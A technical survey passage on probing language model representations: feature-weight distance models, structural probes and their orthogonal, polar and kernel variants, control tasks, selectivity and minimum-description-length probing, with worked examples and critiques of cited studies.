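The constraint that Jalouzot and colleagues place on W does not always preserve the properties of a distance when W includes interactions, although they say it does. Suppose that W = vvᵀ, with v = (1, 1, −1) for three features A, B and C. The predicted distance is 0 between prompts that differ only in A and C, 0 between prompts that differ only in B and C, and 2 between prompts that differ only in A and B. Two prompts can therefore be 2 apart while both are at distance 0 from a third, which breaks the triangle inequality. The problem arises because Δ records whether a feature differs but not in which direction. A diagonal W with non-negative weights does not have this problem.

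### Feature importance

The size of a weight depends on the scale of the distances and on correlations between features, so Jalouzot and colleagues rank features by importance instead. After fitting the weights, they shuffle one feature's values and measure how much worse the model predicts distances for inputs not used in the fitting. If shuffling a feature doesn't change the model's accuracy, its importance is zero.

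The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2025) warns that simple shuffling sometimes highlights features that merely correlate with others. The 2024 study of BERT instead used conditional shuffling, which shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. This does not work when two features always occur together, because nothing is left to shuffle.

Importance also exaggerates differences between weights. In a least-squares fit with independent features, shuffling raises the expected squared error by twice the feature's variance times the square of its weight. The four prompts show roughly this pattern. There are two other ways to divide them into equal groups, and the table gives the average increase in total squared error when one of those divisions replaces the true one. (A real study would calculate this on held-out prompts.)

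| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of name | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Weight of activity | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Error added by shuffling names | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Error added by shuffling activities | 0.09 | 0.62 |

The activity weight rises by a factor of 2.4, but its importance rises more than sixfold. The BERT study plots importances on a logarithmic scale, where a gap between two importances looks about twice as large as the gap between the corresponding weights would.

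### Ranks in place of squared distances

For their comparison of 43 language models, Jalouzot and colleagues changed the objective from minimising squared errors to maximising Spearman's correlation between predicted and measured distances. Exact ranks change in jumps, so the fit uses a smooth approximation suitable for gradient descent. The revised method also learns the off-diagonal entries of W and accepts graded features such as word frequency, using the absolute difference between two values as the entry in the difference vector. Importance became the drop in Spearman's correlation on held-out sentences.

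Ranks suit comparisons between models because the scale of hidden states is arbitrary and differs from one model to the next, but they discard information. For the four prompts without examples, the three kinds of pair fall in the same order whenever both weights are positive and the name's is larger than the activity's, so weights of 0.45 and 0.17 get the same score as 0.31 and 0.30. A larger design with many features narrows the possible weights more. For a small crossed design, where the researcher wants to know how much a weight has changed, least squares on a fixed scale seems better.

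### What the method found in BERT

Google released BERT in 2018, and it is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers and 768 values in each hidden state. Unlike current chat models, it uses attention that passes information in both directions. The 2024 study is therefore more a test of the method than a guide to how current models represent language.

Jalouzot and colleagues generated four sets of sentences from hand-written grammars:

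| Dataset | Sentences | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 522 | 9 | Which princess sang? |
| Relative clauses | 7,680 | 14 | The woman who sees the princess admires the actress. |
| Long-range agreement | 7,680 | 14 | The woman near the princesses sees the actress. |
| Large set | 3,120 | 25 | Everyone sees himself. |

The study took one vector per sentence from each layer, at a special marker that BERT's training uses to summarise the text. Strong correlations between features remained only in the large set, so its feature importances are less reliable.

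In the short sentences, the difference between statements and questions ("He smiles" versus "Who smiles?") had the highest importance in every layer. The type of subject ("He smiles" versus "The boy smiles") came next, followed by tense and grammatical person. Tense peaked at layer 5, and person became statistically significant only from layer 7. The order was the same in all 25 additional copies of BERT trained with different random seeds.

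When the same sentences were run through an untrained BERT, the feature importances stayed largely constant across the layers. Even random weights carry differences between words into the vectors, so a non-zero importance alone is not evidence of learning. The rises at particular layers are better evidence, because they appear only in the trained models.

The sharpest change was in the relative-clause feature "attachment site", which records whether the clause belongs to the sentence's subject or object. In a shorter paper under the same title, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) report that its importance was negligible in early layers and rose more than a thousandfold at layer 5. If importance grows roughly with the square of the weight here too, a thousandfold rise corresponds to about a 30-fold rise in squared distance and less than a sixfold rise in distance. That is still a large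 change, but it looks larger on the logarithmic plot.

A linear classifier showed none of this, scoring at or near the ceiling in every layer for each of the four most important features in a dataset. Jalouzot and colleagues present the contrast as evidence that decoding is prone to false positives. That seems too harsh here, since the sentences do contain these features and the classifier correctly finds that the information is present.

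Plots of the sentence vectors showed clusters within clusters. At layer 7, sentences separated first by whether the subject was singular or plural, then by attachment site, then by verb. Unequal weights are enough to produce this pattern, which the 2024 paper calls a hierarchical organisation. In the earlier example with weights of 100 for wording and 4 for slope, each wording forms a large cluster containing two small ones, although neither feature depends on the other.

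### When a small movement matters

Jalouzot and colleagues (2024) argue that distances are informative about computation because nearby vectors are easily confused and tend to have similar effects on later layers, while distant ones can have very different effects. This is plausible as a tendency, but later layers multiply hidden states by learned weights, which can amplify directions in which the vectors hardly differ and suppress directions in which they differ a lot.

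In the earlier case of 4,000 standardised dimensions, where 40 separate the activities and 1,000 separate the names, the fit recovers weights of exactly 0.02 for the activity and 0.5 for the name. These weights are more informative than the negative alignment. But if the model computes its answer from the 40 dimensions alone, the activity determines the output even though its weight is 1/25 of the name's.

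The comparison of 43 models acknowledges in its limitations section that a localised mechanism could compute a feature perfectly even if the feature has little importance at the level of the whole layer. It therefore recommends combining the method with causal analyses and studies of individual units.

In their work on BERT, they fitted a separate model to each of the 768 units in a layer and grouped the units by which features predicted their activity. The 2025 paper reports that in layer 5, all 258 units in one group responded mainly to the difference between statements and questions, and 130 of the 136 units in another responded mainly to tense. The best predictions of distance came from 10 to 100 well-chosen units rather than the full layer. Fitting the weights to subsets of units can therefore reveal a feature that is harder to detect in the whole layer. The two papers differ on how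 general the specialisation is. The 2024 version reports no specialisation for these features in later layers, apart from a group for statements and questions, while the 2025 abstract claims specialisation in all layers.

The importances also depend on which features the researcher lists. If a model relies on a feature missing from the list, the fit can only divide the distances among the listed features, and may assign the missing feature's share to one that correlates with it. Held-out accuracy gives some warning of this. In the study of 43 models, the correlation between predicted and measured distances was only about 0.2 in the earliest and latest layers, so even the most important feature there explains little of the arrangement. The study's sentences were also synthetic and covered a narrow range of constructions. The BERT study assumed that features do not interact, an acknowledged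 simplification.

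## Fitting a constrained map to the activations: structural probes and their variants

Weights on features describe the unmodified hidden states, so a feature that occupies few dimensions gets a small weight even if the model relies on it. Another approach fixes the hypothesised distances and learns which directions in the hidden states to compare. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the best-known probe of this kind, the structural probe, to test whether language models arrange their representations of a sentence's words according to its grammar.

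### One linear map and a table of distances

A dependency parse tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "Dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, so each noun is one link from "chase" and two links from the other noun. Tree distance can differ greatly from distance in the text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is right before "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away.

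The hypothesis is that some linear map makes the squared distances between hidden states equal to the tree distances. For two words with hidden states h_i and h_j, the predicted distance is

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The matrix B has k rows and one column for each dimension of the hidden states, so it turns every hidden state into k weighted sums of its entries. The same B applies to all sentences.

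Suppose the hidden states of "dogs", "chase" and "cats" are (0, 0, 7), (1, 0, −4) and (1, 1, 2). Their squared distances are 122 for dogs–chase, 37 for chase–cats and 27 for dogs–cats, so the two nouns are closest. A matrix B that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third moves the words to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The squared distances are now 1, 1 and 2, which match the distances in the parse tree.

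Training adjusts B by gradient descent to minimise

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_i,j |d_tree(i, j) − d_B(i, j)²|

where s runs over the sentences and |s| is the number of words in a sentence. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which contain many more pairs, from dominating the sum. If A stands for BᵀB, the predicted distance is (h_i − h_j)ᵀ A (h_i − h_j). This has the same form as the metric-learning model of the previous section, with differences between hidden states in place of differences between features.

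Distances alone don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe, in which ‖Bh_i‖² should equal the number of links between word i and the root of the tree.

### Why squared distances

Ordinary distances, without squaring, can exactly fit a chain of three words, because three points on a straight line can have distances of 1, 1 and 2. They cannot exactly fit a tree that branches. In "Dogs often chase cats", the verb has three neighbours, each of them one link from the verb and two links from the others. With ordinary distances, "chase" would have to lie halfway between "dogs" and "cats" and also halfway between "dogs" and "often", which would put "cats" and "often" at the same point.

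With squared distances, "chase" can sit at the origin and its three neighbours one unit along three perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two neighbours is 1 + 1 = 2. The same construction works for every tree. Each link has length 1 and its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, so a path of p links covers a squared distance of p. The chain at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the simplest case.

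Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice but did not explain why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) offered an explanation by proving that a tree of n words can always be embedded in n − 1 dimensions so that squared distances equal tree distances. However, squared distances can violate the triangle inequality (three evenly spaced points on a line give 1, 1 and 4). Taking the square root restores it without changing how the pairs rank by distance.

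### Recovering the trees

To turn predicted distances into a tree, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to start from any word and repeatedly add the unconnected word that is closest to a connected one. In the example, this procedure links "dogs" to "chase" first, then "cats" to "chase".

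The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of true links that appear in the recovered tree. Distance Spearman is the rank correlation between the true and predicted distances from each word to the others, averaged over sentences of 5 to 50 words.

Hewitt and Manning probed BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent language model, on parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The table compares the models' best layers with four baselines.

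| Vectors | UUAS | Distance Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

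The untrained layer is the most informative baseline. Its random weights encode no grammar, but they mix information between neighbouring words, which is enough for the probe to recover 59.8 per cent of the links. We can therefore credit training with roughly 23 of BERT-large's 82 points. The depth probe identified the root of the sentence 90.1 per cent of the time on layer 16 of BERT-large, compared with 64.4 per cent on the untrained layer.

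Hewitt and Manning expected a neural network probe to recover more links than a linear map. They chose the linear map to test a strict claim, that every pair of words in the sentence lies at the right distance. Even a linear map may use cues other than grammar, as *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* found by testing probes on nonsense words.

### The rank of B

The main setting is k, the number of rows in B, which caps its rank, or how many independent directions it can use. For BERT-large, a square matrix has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, about a million, while k = 64 leaves 65,536. Hewitt and Manning trained probes of different ranks on ELMo and both sizes of BERT, and the share of recovered links stopped rising at a rank of 64 or 128. They read this as a sign that the models hold syntax in a small part of their hidden states. A rank of 64 has since become a common choice.

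For an exact fit, each link in the tree needs a direction perpendicular to all the others, so a sentence of n words requires a rank of at least n − 1. A rank of 64 is therefore enough for sentences of up to 65 words, which covers every sentence length that Hewitt and Manning scored. The plateau may partly reflect the size of the trees and not only how compactly the models store them.

### A perfect fit that means nothing

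A probe can reproduce every hypothesised distance in its training data even if the hypothesis is false. Take n vectors h_1, …, h_n and suppose they are affinely independent, which means that none of the n − 1 differences h_2 − h_1, …, h_n − h_1 is a weighted sum of the others. Now choose any target positions t_1, …, t_n. The probe reproduces all the distances between them if

B(h_i − h_1) = t_i − t_1 for i = 2, …, n

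A linear map can send linearly independent vectors anywhere, so a suitable B always exists. If the columns of X are the differences between the vectors and the columns of T are the differences between the targets, one solution is

B = T(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

which gives BX = T. The proof never uses any information about how the model arranged the vectors. The targets could come from the true labels or from shuffled ones.

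A set of n vectors in m dimensions can be affinely independent only if n − 1 is at most m, and when that condition holds, they nearly always are. The slope study by Yousefi and colleagues uses 256 prompts, which give 255 differences from any one prompt in a space of several thousand dimensions. A structural probe trained on all 256 prompts could therefore place them in any arrangement.

Limiting the rank does not prevent this. A matrix with k rows can still produce any arrangement that fits into k dimensions, and many hypotheses about tasks need very few dimensions. For example, if B has a single row of 4,000 weights, it can put 256 prompts at any positions along a line, including positions that correspond to shuffled slopes.

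The syntax studies have much more data relative to the size of the vectors. The English Web Treebank, which several of them use, contains 254,820 words in 16,622 sentences. Its trees have about 238,000 links, each of which sets a condition on the same B, while BERT-large has only 1,024 dimensions. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) tested whether structural probes could fit arbitrary trees by training them on random ones. Even on the training sentences, the predicted distances correlated with the random ones at only 0.24, compared with 0.84 for real trees on new sentences. A few hundred prompts don't give this protection against overfitting, so only scores on held-out prompts are trustworthy.

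### The same map with a parser's loss

The training loss also affects how much structure a probe appears to find. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) keeps the matrix B and the distance function but replaces the loss with one from an ordinary parser. For each sentence, the new loss is the total length of the true tree minus that of the shortest possible tree, both measured under B. It is zero when the true tree is the shortest, even if the individual distances are wrong.

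They compared the two on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser recovered more links in seven of them, leading by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance Spearman in all nine. A tree and its complete table of distances determine each other, so the two scores can disagree only because both fits are imperfect.

The two scores can be far apart. In a chain of ten words, for example, B could place linked words at a squared distance of 1 and all other pairs at 2. The minimum spanning tree would then be correct, giving a UUAS of 100. But the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs would be only 0.70, because B gives words two links apart the same distance as words nine links apart.

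Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS. When they recomputed the distances from each recovered tree, the average gap in distance Spearman shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. They also argue that anyone who introduces a new metric should justify it. Their case is convincing if the aim is to find as much syntax as possible, but UUAS tests only whether the nearest words are the right ones, and Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis covers all pairs of words. Distance Spearman is closer to that hypothesis, although it also uses only the order of the distances. The most direct test would be the average error of the predicted distances on held-out sentences.

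### Does a non-linear probe find more?

The restriction to linear maps may seem arbitrary, since nothing guarantees that a model stores syntax in a form that a linear map can reach. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, relaxed it without adding parameters. They used kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors and from which one can compute a distance. The most successful was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives

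d(i, j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, this raised UUAS in all six languages tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and they suggested that the kernel works because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism.

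That conclusion does not follow from the result. The RBF distance rises whenever the squared distance ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² rises, so for any given B, both distances rank all pairs in the same order. The minimum spanning tree and distance Spearman depend only on that order. A linear probe using the matrix B that White and colleagues trained with the kernel would therefore recover the same trees and get the same scores. This means a better linear map existed, but training with the original loss did not find it.

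The likely reason also explains the parser's success. The squared RBF distance can never exceed 2, and pairs that are already far apart have almost no influence on training, so the fit concentrates on nearby words. White and colleagues use this point to explain why distance Spearman improved in only three of the six languages. Their polynomial kernel, which can change the order of the pairs, beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil.

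*Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (Pal and Pawar, 2024) reports that the kernel probes could not be reproduced from their published description. Pal and Pawar's own version, which applies a non-linear function to each word separately, scored 69.7 against 66.7 for the linear probe on the last layer of BERT-base, and 60.8 against 60.1 on BERT-large.

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) tests whether the trees fit better in hyperbolic space, whose curvature suits branching structures, than in Euclidean space. It reports that a hyperbolic probe recovers the distances in the trees more accurately than a Euclidean probe.

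### One rotation for several structures

Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal probe splits B into a rotation and a scaling. Any matrix can be written as B = UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances, and D is diagonal. Since U does not change the distances after the map, it drops out:

d(i, j)² = ‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here s is the list of diagonal entries of D, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The probe rotates the hidden states and then stretches or shrinks each new axis.

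For a single structure, this is the earlier hypothesis in different notation. The hypothesis becomes stronger if several structures share one rotation V and each has its own scaling s. The claim is then that the model represents the structures along a common set of perpendicular axes, and the scalings show which axes each one uses.

Limisiewicz and Mareček tested this on BERT-large with three kinds of distance: in the parse tree, in the text, and in WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that a dog is a kind of animal. When fitted to one structure at a time, the probe with the rotation did almost as well as the ordinary structural probe, with correlations of 0.842 against 0.843 for parse trees and 0.803 against 0.816 for WordNet. Scaling the original dimensions without rotating them reached only 0.513 for parse trees, so the relevant directions do not line up with individual units.

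Most of the scaling factors shrank to zero. The probe used 189 of the 1,024 axes for distances in parse trees, 98 for distances in the text, and 399, the most, for the random trees. In joint training, parse trees and WordNet shared no axes. This design could test whether a model represents the activity and the name in separate directions.

### Angles for the type of relation

The structural probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because the distances between words in the parse tree are the same. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) added the hypothesis that the direction from one word to another encodes the relation between them. After the map, the difference vectors of all subject–verb pairs should be parallel to each other and at right angles to those of, say, all verb–object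 pairs.

The polar probe learns one matrix B by minimising the structural probe's loss plus ten times a second loss. For two pairs of linked words with difference vectors u and v, the second loss is

(cos(Bu, Bv) − c)²

where c is 1 if the two relations have the same type and 0 otherwise. To label a new link, the probe compares its difference vector with the average vector for each type. The sign of the cosine shows which word depends on which.

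Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the probe on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, and it worked best at layer 16 in all three. The share of links recovered with the right direction and type was 62.9 per cent for Llama, 60.6 per cent for Mistral and 70.2 per cent for BERT-large. The polar probe's angles distinguished same-type from different-type relations with an AUC of 95 per cent, where 50 is chance, and a polar probe trained on a model with random weights did no better than chance. The raw hidden states reached 80 per cent and the structural probe only 74, which shows that a map trained only on distances can make other information harder to read than it is in the raw states.

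The additional requirement did not lower the share of undirected links recovered, so the two hypotheses are compatible. DepProbe, described in *Sort by Structure* (2022), also recovers labelled trees, but it uses a second matrix for the labels. Its results therefore do not show that one space holds both kinds of information.

### Structural probes on newer models

Recent studies have mostly kept the 2019 design and changed what they test with it. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores a rank-64 probe separately for each type of grammatical relation, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) tracks how the tree builds up from layer to layer.

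Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for weaknesses in the structural and polar probes, using the same three models as before and 80,000 constructed sentences. Both probes tend to link words that are close together. Moving a verb from the first to the third position after its subject lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes also did worse on deeply nested sentences, and at a depth of ten links they were no better than the raw hidden states. The predictability of the words made little difference.

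Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained rank-64 probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families. They then applied the probes, without further training, to questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The lower subject and its verb ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate") are one link apart in all three questions, so a perfect probe would give the same distance for each. At most layers of all 13 models, the probe's distance was longer in the second question than in the first, and shorter in the third. Chen and Chin argue that this matches phase theory, a proposal in linguistics about which parts of a sentence form closed units. They say the differences must come from the model and not from what the probe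 learned to fit, because the tree distance is constant.

This argument seems too quick, because a probe can make different errors on different constructions even if the correct distance is the same. Ordinary text presumably contains many more pairs like "he ate" than like "him eat", which could make the predicted distance for the third question more accurate and therefore shorter. The second question has "to" between the two words, and the 2025 study showed that probes predict larger distances between separated words. Together, these two effects would produce the same pattern. The differences are also small, at 5 to 20 per cent of the baseline distance. Chen and Chin have better evidence from an experiment in which they swapped the hidden states of the main verb without changing the text. This shifted the two word pairs they measured in opposite directions, as phase theory predicts, but in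 only 8 of the 13 models.

### From words to whole texts

All these probes compare words within one sentence. A hypothesis about tasks compares prompts, so each text needs a single vector. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, took this step with human ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning. They rescaled the ratings to differences l_ij between 0 and 1 and trained a matrix M to minimise

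(‖M(r_i − r_j)‖ − l_ij)²

where r_i is the vector of sentence i. The distance is not squared here, because the targets do not come from a tree. The table shows the highest correlations with the ratings among the layers they tabulate.

| Model | Raw vectors | After the map | Dimensions after the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.58 | 0.77 | 64–128 |
| BERT-large | 0.58 | 0.71 | 64 |
| T5-large | 0.54 | 0.74 | 128–256 |
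| GPT-2 large | 0.35 | 0.57 | 16 |
| Llama 7B | 0.43 | 0.58 | 16 |
| OPT 30B | 0.49 | 0.56 | 8 |

The last three models generate text from left to right and did worse than the others. But Nikolaev and Padó used the last token's hidden state for these models and an average over all tokens for the rest, so the choice of vector may explain part of the gap.

Larger maps often did worse. In the last layer of BERT-large, the correlation fell from 0.71 with 64 dimensions to 0.57 with 128. A larger matrix can do everything a smaller one can, so the drop must come from the fitting. Overfitting is one possible cause. Another is that training stopped before the map had learned much, which would explain why the largest maps scored about the same as the raw vectors (0.56 and 0.58). A researcher should therefore try several ranks and choose between them on data separate from the final test.

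Nikolaev and Padó also tested whether a sentence lies closer to one that follows from it than to one that contradicts it. If q is the distance to the first and r the distance to the second, the loss is max(0, q − r), which penalises only the wrong order. The best models got the order right in 94 per cent of cases in one dataset, 91 per cent in another and 70 per cent in a third, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A stricter version, based on cosines, required positive values for sentences that follow and negative values for contradictions. Its best scores were 77, 86 and 61 per cent. It also worked best with at most 16 dimensions, while the first version needed at least 128 on the two easier datasets. The number of dimensions a structure seems to occupy therefore depends on how the researcher formulates the hypothesis.

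### Writing a probe for a task feature

To test a hypothesis about a task, the researcher replaces the tree distances with a table D of hypothesised distances between prompts and minimises

Σ |D_ij − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

over all pairs of training prompts. The units of D do not matter, because B can stretch the space. Its form matters a great deal, as these four hypotheses show:

| Hypothesis | D_ij | Dimensions for an exact fit |
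|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the same activity coincide, and different activities are equally far apart | 0 or 1 | Number of activities − 1 |
| Name and activity occupy separate directions | Number of features that differ | (Names − 1) + (activities − 1) |
| Slopes lie on a straight line | (difference in slope)² | 1 |
| Slopes lie in order along a path that turns at every step | Difference in slope | Number of slopes − 1 |

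The third and fourth hypotheses are easy to confuse. Take slopes of 10, 15 and 20, and measure differences in steps of 5. The third hypothesis gives squared distances of 1 between 10 and 15, 1 between 15 and 20, and 4 between 10 and 20, which only a straight line can produce. The fourth gives 1, 1 and 2, the same as for "Dogs chase cats", so the slopes would sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher who copies the syntax probe and uses plain differences as the target squared distances would be testing for a path with right-angled turns, probably unintentionally.

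In the earlier example of two slopes and two wordings, a map that drops the first number fits the slope hypothesis, and a map that drops the second fits the wording hypothesis just as well. A constrained map can therefore show that an arrangement exists in some part of the hidden states, but not that it is the dominant one, which is what feature weights measure.

Held-out prompts can also contain values absent from training. For example, a probe for slopes could be trained on lines with slopes of 10, 15, 25 and 30, then tested on prompts with a slope of 20. If the model arranges slopes along a line, the probe should place the new prompts halfway between 15 and 25. A logistic regression can't be tested this way because it has no output for a slope that wasn't in its training data.

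## How much freedom to give the probe

A structural probe with a single row of weights can put 256 prompts at any positions along a line if their vectors are affinely independent. A linear classifier can therefore fit any assignment of two labels to those prompts by putting the prompts with one label on one side of zero and the rest on the other. There are 2²⁵⁶ such assignments, or about 10⁷⁷.

Reducing the dimensions first limits this freedom. Let C(n, d) be the number of two-way labellings of n points that a linear classifier can fit in d dimensions when the points are in general position, with no more than d of them on any flat boundary. A new point extends each of these labellings in at least one way, and in both ways if the boundary can pass through the new point. Fixing one point of the boundary costs it one dimension of freedom, so

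C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

With C(1, d) = C(n, 0) = 2, the solution is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients (n − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to d. For 256 prompts, the classifier can fit every labelling in 255 dimensions, exactly half in 127 dimensions, and fewer than one in a thousand in 100 dimensions.

A held-out score fixes the most obvious part of the problem. If every prompt gets its own random label, a classifier that fits the training prompts perfectly will still be at chance on new ones. But a good held-out score doesn't show what the probe has learned. The 256 prompts in the slope study by Yousefi and colleagues describe only 16 lines, so a random split will normally put prompts about the same line in both sets. A probe could learn to recognise each line from its coordinates and recall its slope, even if the model never computed the slope. Holding out whole lines would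 prevent this, but a flexible probe could still calculate the slope from the coordinates itself.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by recall alone. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible labels. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by identifying each word and recalling its label. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

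Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo above its word vectors.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

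The large networks gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the control task. Fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could all raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual remedy at the time, did not consistently raise selectivity, and it lowered the two-layer network's from 4.2 to 3.4.

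Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help the probe on both tasks.

The corresponding control for the slope study would shuffle the slopes among the 16 lines and give all prompts about a line the same shuffled slope. A constrained probe needs another control because it tests an arrangement. Suppose the hypothesis places the eight slopes in order along a line in the vector space. The researcher can keep prompts with the same slope together but permute the eight values, relabelling 10 as 25 and 25 as 15, for example. In several thousand dimensions, a map with a single row can usually put eight separate clusters in any order, and new prompts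 from those clusters will fall in the same order. If the permuted order fits held-out prompts as well as the true order, the probe has shown that the vectors separate the slopes but not that they order them.

For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, a study of geographical knowledge, replaces the difference in accuracy with a ratio of errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) defines the probe error reduction as

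1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

and averages the control over ten random permutations of the targets. An error of 2 on the real slopes and 8 on permuted ones would give 0.75.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Mean selectivity, the AUC on the real labels minus the AUC on the shuffled labels, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

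Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) question the use of selectivity to choose probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a word's part of speech partly requires memory. The control task also differs from language because it gives each word a single fixed label, as if "love" were always a noun or always a verb.

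*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the probe alone learns the control task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The vectors can help even when the labels are random, because a vector that makes a word easy to identify also makes its random label easy to learn. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, therefore depends on both the probe and the vectors. It is most useful for comparing probes on the same layer, because a difference between layers may only show that one of them makes words easier to identify.

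### Charging the probe for the data it needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the true label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits for K possible labels, which is 3 bits for eight slopes. Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed for him to obtain one.

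The online code does this by having both of them train the probe on the labels sent so far. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent. The total length over S blocks is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1), with i running from 1 to S − 1

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the true labels of the next one.

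Here is an invented example for the slope task, with 256 prompts and two layers that a probe reads equally well in the end.

| Prompts sent | Prompts trained on | Bits per prompt, layer A | Bits per prompt, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 17–32 | 16 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| 33–64 | 32 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 65–128 | 64 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 129–256 | 128 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total bits | | 160 | 292 |

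Without a probe, the labels would take 768 bits. Both layers allow compression, but the message for layer B is nearly twice as long because the probe needs more examples to find the slopes there.

The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, training produces a narrower distribution β, and the length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | h_i)]

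The first term measures how far β has moved from α, so it is larger when the weights need precise values. The second is the average code length of the labels under probes with weights θ drawn from β.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the length of the online code in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code, real | Code, control |
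|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

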